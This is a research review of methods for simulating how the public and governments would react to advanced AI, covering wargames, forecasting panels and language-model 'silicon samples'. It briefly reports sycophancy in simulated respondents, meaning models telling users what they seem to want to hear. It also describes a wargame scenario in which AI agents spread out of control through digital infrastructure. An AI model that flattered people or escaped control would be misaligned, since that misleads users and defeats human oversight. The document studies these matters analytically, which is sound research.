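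RAND, an American research organisation, runs shorter exercises called Day After AGI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly an AI system that can do any intellectual task a person can. Ten to sixteen people, chosen for their careers and knowledge, spend two hours working through a crisis in two turns. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs in which the players act as senior members of the US National Security Council. In the first turn, a massive cyberattack hits the country and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second, set about a week later, investigators trace it to AI agents that are spreading out of control through the world's digital infrastructure. The players recommend a response to the president in each turn.

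No one plays the public here either. The players mainly asked for faster ways to analyse AI systems, sturdier infrastructure and a response plan written in advance. That suits an exercise meant to find gaps in the government's preparations. But in a real crisis of this kind, people might rush to withdraw their bank deposits or demand retaliation against China within days, and either would limit the president's options.

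Four runs are also too few to estimate how likely an outcome is. If something never happens in *n* independent runs, its probability in the game could still, at the usual 95% confidence level, be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

which is 53% for 4 runs and 7% for 43. Even those limits apply to the real world only if the players behave as real people would.

An exercise about AI and animal welfare comes closer to testing public pressure. Sentient Futures' *AGI × Animals Wargame* describes a three-hour game held in Warsaw in September 2025 and adapted from the AI Futures Project's exercise. Nineteen leaders of the animal movement played governments, AI companies, meat producers, makers of alternative proteins, campaigners, funders and the media over four rounds. The scenario opened in January 2029, with China introducing AI-run farms for caged chickens at home and in parts of Africa. American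 companies reached AGI after the second round.

Mass mobilisation had little success. Huge campaigns against the farms in several African regions had little effect on consumers, who could buy cheap chicken. In the United States, the government revoked some groups' non-profit status, and fear of war pushed animal welfare off the agenda. Vegan employees at an AI company went on strike over the use of its technology in farming and briefly succeeded, but the government ordered the company to fire them after AGI made them replaceable.

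The strike shows why role-play is worthwhile, since a modeller might not have thought of it. Staff can restrain an AI company only while the company needs them, so a simulation could make strikes less powerful as AI takes over more of the company's work.

But the game can't show that mass mobilisation would fail. Nobody played consumers or voters, so the people in the room had to judge how those groups would react. One participant said the players who represented animal groups were badly underprepared. The format also gave campaigns little time. A campaign with a 20% chance of success in any six months has a 74% chance of succeeding at least once in three years, but only a 36% chance if the game allows it two attempts.

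The result also does not carry over easily to a backlash against AI, because the campaigners were asking people to give up cheap food for the sake of animals, whereas someone who fears losing a job to AI has a personal reason to act. Sentient Futures presents the game as a starting point for thinking about strategy, not as a prediction.

Organisers could give the public a bigger part without much extra work. One team could play several groups of voters, using current survey figures, and decide after each round how worried each group is and whether it would vote on the issue. Or a facilitator could run a few equations on a laptop between rounds and announce the new poll results. Running half the games each way would show how much the outcome depends on the players' own ideas about the public.

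### Forecasts

Forecasters give probabilities that anyone can later check. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly questions AI experts, members of the public, and superforecasters, who are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a round that ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Three of its questions bear on how governments and societies might react, or on what they might have to react to:

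| Event | Median expert | Median superforecaster | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US, UK or EU restricts the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds | 25% by 2028, 50% by 2030, 75% by 2034 | 50% by 2030 | – |
| AI causes an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 62% by 2050 | 70% by 2050 | 35% by 2050 |
| Two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies become authoritarian by 2040, if AI progresses rapidly | about 25% | – | – |

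The spread of dates in the first row shows how uncertain a typical expert was, not how much the experts disagreed. The disagreement appears in their written reasons. Those who expected an early restriction thought AI had already become dangerous enough for one, and cited Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model. Those who expected a later one thought voluntary restraint by companies would replace government action.

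Two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of foreigners' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The order didn't count as a restriction, because Anthropic had already released both models. A modeller who used the LEAP figure as the chance of any government intervention would therefore underestimate it.

The experts' dates can be converted into yearly probabilities. The chance that no restriction has happened falls from 75% in 2028 to 50% in 2030, which implies about an 18% chance of a restriction each year if none has happened yet. Between 2030 and 2034 the yearly chance is about 16%. But a simulation that draws government action at random from these probabilities makes it exogenous, so the government is as likely to act in a calm year as after a disaster.

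To link government action to events, forecasters would have to say how likely a restriction is if a major accident happens and how likely it is if none does. The existing answers limit how much an accident can matter. If a major harm event happens by 2050, the experts think there is a one in four chance that it comes by 2031, which makes about 15% overall. Suppose such an event made a restriction certain. For the total to be 50%, the chance of a restriction without one would still have to be

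(0.50 − 0.15) / 0.85 = 0.41

This is rough because it combines medians from separate questions with slightly different dates. But it suggests the experts mostly expect governments to act without waiting for a major disaster.

Some forecasts already account for society's reaction. Some LEAP forecasters doubted that AI would kill a tenth of humanity because they expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first. A modeller who used their risk estimate and then added a public that responds to warnings would count that response twice.

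The published results include no forecast of public opinion itself, although a question about it would be easy to write and score. For example, the panel could forecast the share of people who will tell Gallup in 2027 that AI does more harm than good, once assuming a serious accident and once assuming none.

### From persona to answer

A silicon sample is a set of survey answers produced by a language model told to answer as particular kinds of people. The idea goes back to *Out of One, Many* (2023), by Lisa Argyle and colleagues, who gave GPT-3 short descriptions of real respondents to an American election survey. According to *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (Wang, 2026), the relationships among GPT-3's answers to a set of political questions were similar to those among the human answers.

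To simulate a poll with a language model, a researcher writes a profile of a person, for example a 45-year-old nurse in Portugal who left school at 18 and distrusts parliament. The researcher gives the model the profile, a question and the permitted answers, and tells it to reply as that person. The model returns a number from the answer scale. A setting called temperature controls how much its replies vary at random. The researcher repeats this for thousands of profiles and adds up the answers as if they came from a real poll.

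*synthetic respondents*, a set of research notes, distinguishes two uses of the method. Some researchers want only the distribution of answers in a group, such as Republicans aged 30 to 45. Others build a "digital twin" to predict one specific person's answers.

### Right totals, wrong people

A silicon sample can get every total right even if none of its simulated people has the same combination of views as a real person. Suppose half of a town's residents think AI is dangerous and want strict rules, while the other half hold neither view. If half the simulated people hold only the first view and the other half hold only the second, both totals are 50%, as in the town, but no simulated person matches a real resident on both questions.

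Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, measured this problem with 100 questions from each of two American surveys. They calculated

gap = *D*(human to nearest simulated person) / *D*(human to nearest other human)

where *D* is the distance that 95% of the humans fall within. A gap of 1 means that the simulated people cover the population as well as another human sample would.

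| Source of simulated people | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Six language models | 1.20–1.28 | 1.28–1.37 |
| Each answer drawn independently from the human totals | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Statistical model of how pairs of answers go together | 1.04 | 1.09 |

Drawing each answer independently ignores how a person's views are related, yet it did better than all six language models. Larger models and longer prompts narrowed or removed the difference, but none beat the statistical model of pairs. The statistical methods had an advantage, because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted them to the same people they were trying to match. But a modeller who has a survey can do the same. The Bayesian network of German attitudes is a tool of this kind, and probably a better source for a starting public than a language model.

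Language models don't predict individuals' answers well. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared four models with a lookup table that gives the most common answer among real people with the same characteristics. The models at best matched the table on American social attitudes, and they were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table on values in 63 countries.

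The models also exaggerated how far identity determines opinion. Political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the simulated answers. The more capable models were at least as bad as the smallest. A simulation that starts from such answers might show the parties far apart on AI before their leaders have taken different sides.

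### A test on Europeans' attitudes to AI

*Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi, 2026) tested the method on attitudes to AI. It used a Eurobarometer survey from April and May 2024, with up to 12,583 people of working age from all 27 EU countries. Four language models received each person's profile, which included their job, country, trust in institutions and exposure to AI at work, but left out the answers the models had to predict.

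Each model answered 18 questions for every person. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues averaged the answers into three scores from 1 to 4, where higher means more favourable. The scores cover broad attitudes to AI and digital technology, the perceived effects of these technologies on working life, and specific workplace uses such as recruitment, monitoring and automated dismissal. For comparison, the team trained conventional prediction programs, including a random forest, on some people's real answers and used them to predict everyone else's.

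| | Broad attitudes: correlation with individuals | Error in the average | Relative spread | Workplace uses: correlation with individuals | Error in the average | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.52 | about 0 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.40 | +0.07 | 0.54 | 0.36 | −0.26 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.38 | −0.02 | 0.85 | 0.37 | −0.27 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.39 | −0.01 | 0.78 | 0.36 | −0.33 | 0.55 |
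| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.37 | −0.18 | 1.33 | 0.29 | −0.69 | 0.56 |

A relative spread of 1 means the simulated people differ from one another as much as real people do. Of the four language models, Claude made the smallest errors about individuals, but its simulated Europeans were too alike. GPT came closest to the real distribution of broad attitudes. The random forest was the most accurate about individuals, but its predictions varied only about half as much as real answers. This is because it predicts the typical answer for a given profile, while real people with the same profile give different answers.

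All four language models underestimated how favourably Europeans viewed workplace AI. Real scores on workplace uses have a standard deviation of about 0.65, calculated from the study's figures, so the models' errors range from about 0.4 to 1 standard deviation. These questions are the closest to what a law on AI at work would cover, so a simulation that used the models' answers without correction would probably overstate demand for such a law.

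The models were better at ranking groups. On broad attitudes, they put age groups and education groups in almost exactly the right order, though they made the differences between age groups 1.3 to 2.1 times too large. On workplace uses, they made the age differences too small and the education differences too large.

At least seven of the ten characteristics that best predicted people's real scores were also among the ten best predictors of the simulated scores. But exposure to AI at work, the strongest predictor of people's real views on workplace uses, was only the fourth-strongest predictor of Claude's answers. That could matter a good deal in a simulation where AI spreads, because people's exposure to it would change.

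D'Ecclesiis and colleagues are cautiously positive about silicon samples and recommend judging each one by its purpose. Their results support using one to guess which groups will be more favourable to AI, but not how favourable they will be. Even the first use may be less reliable than the results suggest, because the models came out after the survey and may have learned from its published results. A single survey also can't show whether simulated Europeans would change their minds when real ones do.

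Simulated country averages were less reliable. Their correlation with the real averages ranged from 0.48 to 0.73 for broad attitudes, and from 0.19 to 0.65 for workplace uses. Wang examined where such country differences come from, using two small language models and 42 questions on other subjects in 30 European countries. When profiles gave only gender, age and year of birth, the typical correlation between simulated and real country averages was −0.03. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52, and adding further details about the person did not consistently improve it.

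The models seem to have based their answers on the country alone, whatever the individual's characteristics. Averaging neighbouring countries' real survey results gave more accurate levels than any version of the models. Wang also found that the models ranked countries backwards on some questions until the ends of the answer scale were labelled in words. A larger model may do better, but a modeller should check for both problems before simulating a country that has no recent survey.

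### Pew's test of digital twins

The Pew Research Center examined whether AI-generated answers could duplicate the results of high-quality polls. Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, answers "Not really". The digital twins that gave the answers estimated the public mood poorly and made especially large errors about Republicans and Black adults. They also tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal (Smith, 2026, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*).

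When nearly all the twins give the same answer, the simulation has no minority that could organise or win people over. If 75% of real people supported a rule but 98% of the twins did, the modeller would see hardly any opposition. The errors about Republicans matter especially for simulating American AI policy, because the growing gap between the parties depends on how Republicans' views develop as well as on Democrats' worries.

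Other tests have found the opposite error, with differences between groups understated. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* reports that a simulated public called THESEUS pulled Democrats, Republicans and independents towards an even split. Its errors were 10 to 14 points within each group, compared with 6.6 points overall. So a modeller can't correct a silicon sample by shrinking every group difference by a standard amount.

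Adding more simulated people doesn't help much either. When THESEUS grew from 500 agents to 5,000, its error fell only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. Ten times as many agents should cut random error by about two thirds, but wouldn't reduce an error they all share.

Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in these results. The Pew Research Center also depends on human respondents, and it objects to the method on principle. Pew says it doesn't use AI to create or model public opinion (Deane, 2026, *How Pew Research Center is – and is not – using AI in our work*). In May 2026 it accepted that AI might in time imitate people's answers more accurately, but argued that the point of polling is to ask real people. That is a strong reason not to publish a silicon sample as a poll, but a weaker objection to using one in a simulation of 2029, because nobody can survey the public of 2029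 yet.

### Agents that talk to one another

Researchers simulate how opinion changes by letting the agents talk to each other. In a typical design, each agent has a persona, a starting view and a memory of what it has read. One agent writes a message, another reads it and reports its current view, and this repeats many times.

Yun-Shiuan Chuang and colleagues tested language-model agents in 2024 on questions with a well-established answer, such as whether global warming is real. The agents converged on the accurate answer, which makes them poor stand-ins for people who resist a scientific consensus. When the team instructed the agents to favour information that confirmed their views, their opinions stayed divided.

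Averaging models also end in agreement, but on a view between people's starting views, whereas these agents moved towards what their training had taught them was true. The instruction to favour confirming information acts rather like bounded confidence, but nobody knows what value of ε it corresponds to. Many questions about AI also have no established answer. If agents discuss whether a licensing law is worth its cost, they may converge on the language model's default view.

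Agents' positions have not always drifted in later simulations. In *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) built a test from 1,260 AI policies and 711 expert analyses, in which agents play the organisations and groups a policy affects. In three simulated discussions of America's 2022 controls on chip exports, no agent changed its position in ten rounds, even when written summaries described a change.

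A single prompt covering every affected group predicted who would gain or lose more accurately than separate agents did. Letting the agents talk to each other for up to 20 rounds did not consistently improve their forecasts.

Le and colleagues then tested whether arguments sway the agents. They took 121 cases in which an agent had accepted a proposal and reran each one, varying what the agent was told. Agents took the proposed action 5.8% of the time without any proposal, 35.5% with the other agent's full pitch, and 40.5% when the prompt only listed the action as an option. The difference between the last two figures could be chance, but the arguments don't seem to have added anything.

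The coalitions agents proposed also depended on the wording of their instructions. In the chip-control scenario, none of 77 coalitions included both American and Chinese actors. When the instructions asked agents to include a partner from the opposing side, 37 of 72 coalitions did. A reader who saw only one of these results could mistake it for a finding about international cooperation.

A simulated public would have the same weakness. If the prompt lists joining a protest among the things a citizen can do, many more agents may join than if they must think of it themselves. A modeller should run both versions and treat the difference as part of the uncertainty. Agents may also influence one another too easily, as they did in the tests of their adoption thresholds.

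### The case for and against simulated people

Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues argued in 2025 that simulations with language models are a promising research method. They accept that simulated people vary too little, carry biases, tell users what they seem to want to hear, and sometimes reason in ways humans don't, and that the simulations may fail in unfamiliar conditions. They think these problems can be solved, mainly by giving the models far more context about each person and training them on social science data. In their view, the method is already good enough for pilot studies.

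Some evidence supports giving language models context about the people they play. Wang cites agents built from people's interviews or survey answers. These agents matched the people's answers 82 to 86% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. For example, if someone repeats 80% of their answers after two weeks, an agent at 85% of that level would match 68% of them.

Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, ran a stricter test than most by registering their predictions before the survey began. They gave GPT-4.1 the profiles of 1,271 people in the Baltimore area, with each person's answers to 258 earlier questions, and had it predict their answers to 22 new ones. The model ranked the questions by average answer fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71, compared with about 0.2 for two simple statistical methods.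 For 14 of the 22 questions, the predicted average was within 0.10 of the real one on a scale from 0 to 1. But the predicted answers varied too little from person to person, with an average variance of 0.06, compared with 0.10 among real residents.

A silicon sample can also stretch a small human survey, and D'Ecclesiis and colleagues point to work that combines the two. In its simplest form, the calculation is

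estimate = average of all simulated answers + average of (real answer − simulated answer)

where the second average covers only people who really took the survey. Suppose 70% of 10,000 simulated people support a rule. Among 500 people who took a real survey, 62% support it, but the model predicted 71%. The corrected estimate is 70 + (62 − 71), or 61%. This works for questions that pollsters can ask today, since it needs some real answers.

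Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, argue that an agent can sound like a voter without deciding as a voter would, and that what people can see and do often matters more than what they say to one another. If a social network stops promoting stories about AI accidents, for example, concern might fall even though nobody has heard a new argument. Agents that only exchange messages can't represent this unless the modeller tells them to be calmer. In a review cited by Le and colleagues, 15 of 35 studies of such agents had checked only whether the results seemed plausible.

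Both sides want more checks against real people, but they disagree about whether passing them justifies trusting a model's answers about conditions that no one has experienced.

### Events unlike anything in the training data

A simulation of advanced AI has to predict how the public would react to events that haven't happened, such as unemployment doubling in a year because of AI. Success on familiar questions is a poor guide to how well it will do this. THESEUS came within about 2 points of real polls on approval of President Trump and on voting for Congress, but it missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions, and feeding it live news did not help.

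Elections are an intermediate case, because the result is new but the subject is familiar. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* covers 14 races. Synthetic data did somewhat worse than polling averages on the same day, typically missing the margin between the parties by 8.3 points, compared with 6.4 for the averages.

The Baltimore questions were new too, but they concerned everyday matters such as shops and travel. Even so, GPT-4.1 predicted that residents walked a few times a week, when the average answer was nearer a few times a month. It also predicted that 64% had opened a window in the past day, but the real figure was 37.5%. People's reactions to losing their profession to a machine are probably harder to predict than everyday habits like these.

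The events of 2026 offer a better test. A researcher could take a language model whose training ended before the break-ins by AI agents became public, use it to run a silicon sample, show the sample the news in the order it appeared, and ask it Navigator Research's question about priorities each month. The share of real Americans who chose AI rose by 10 points between August and October, so a forecast of no change would have missed by 10 points. The model would have to come closer than that forecast without also predicting jumps in months when little changed. The researcher should choose the news items by a fixed rule, because items picked with hindsight could produce the right answer by themselves.

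That test covers only a modest shock. Much of what the models have learned about larger AI disasters probably comes from fiction and commentary, so a simulated public might react as crowds do in films. A modeller could describe the same three-day blackout to different agents, telling each one that the cause was an AI system, a storm or a foreign government. The differences in their reactions would show how much of the response comes from the mention of AI, and the reactions to the storm version could be compared with records of real storm blackouts.

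### When training shapes what a model says about AI

When a language model plays a citizen worried about AI, its answers are about products like itself. Training might make simulated citizens too relaxed about AI, or it might make them too worried, because models learn from a lot of writing about AI's dangers.

The closest evidence is the European test, in which models from four companies all understated support for workplace AI. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues didn't test why. A general bias against AI seems unlikely, because the errors on broad attitudes were small for three of the four models and one model erred on the favourable side. The models may have given strongly negative answers to particular items, such as automated dismissal, or overestimated how much workers mind monitoring.

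A language model's training can shift the opinions it simulates. Amir Taubenfeld and colleagues found in 2024 that agents told to debate as American partisans drifted towards the underlying model's own leanings. When the team retrained the model to have different leanings, the agents shifted towards those instead.

Wang cites research showing that models trained on human feedback most closely resemble wealthier, educated and liberal Americans. It is hard to guess how this would skew their answers about AI, because liberals were more worried about AI than conservatives in 2026, but better-off people tend to be more optimistic about it.

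Paired questions could separate a bias about AI from a more general error. One version would ask whether an AI system should monitor workers' performance, and the other whether a human manager should. If *E* is simulated support minus real support, then

bias about AI = *E*(AI version) − *E*(human version)

Suppose a model understates support by 12 points for monitoring by AI and by 9 points for monitoring by managers. Then only 3 of the 12 points are specific to AI. Companies could test whether the final stages of training caused the bias by asking a model the same questions before and after those stages.

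Modellers would need to repeat the test whenever they switched to a newer language model. Otherwise a change in how a company trains its models could look like a change in public opinion.
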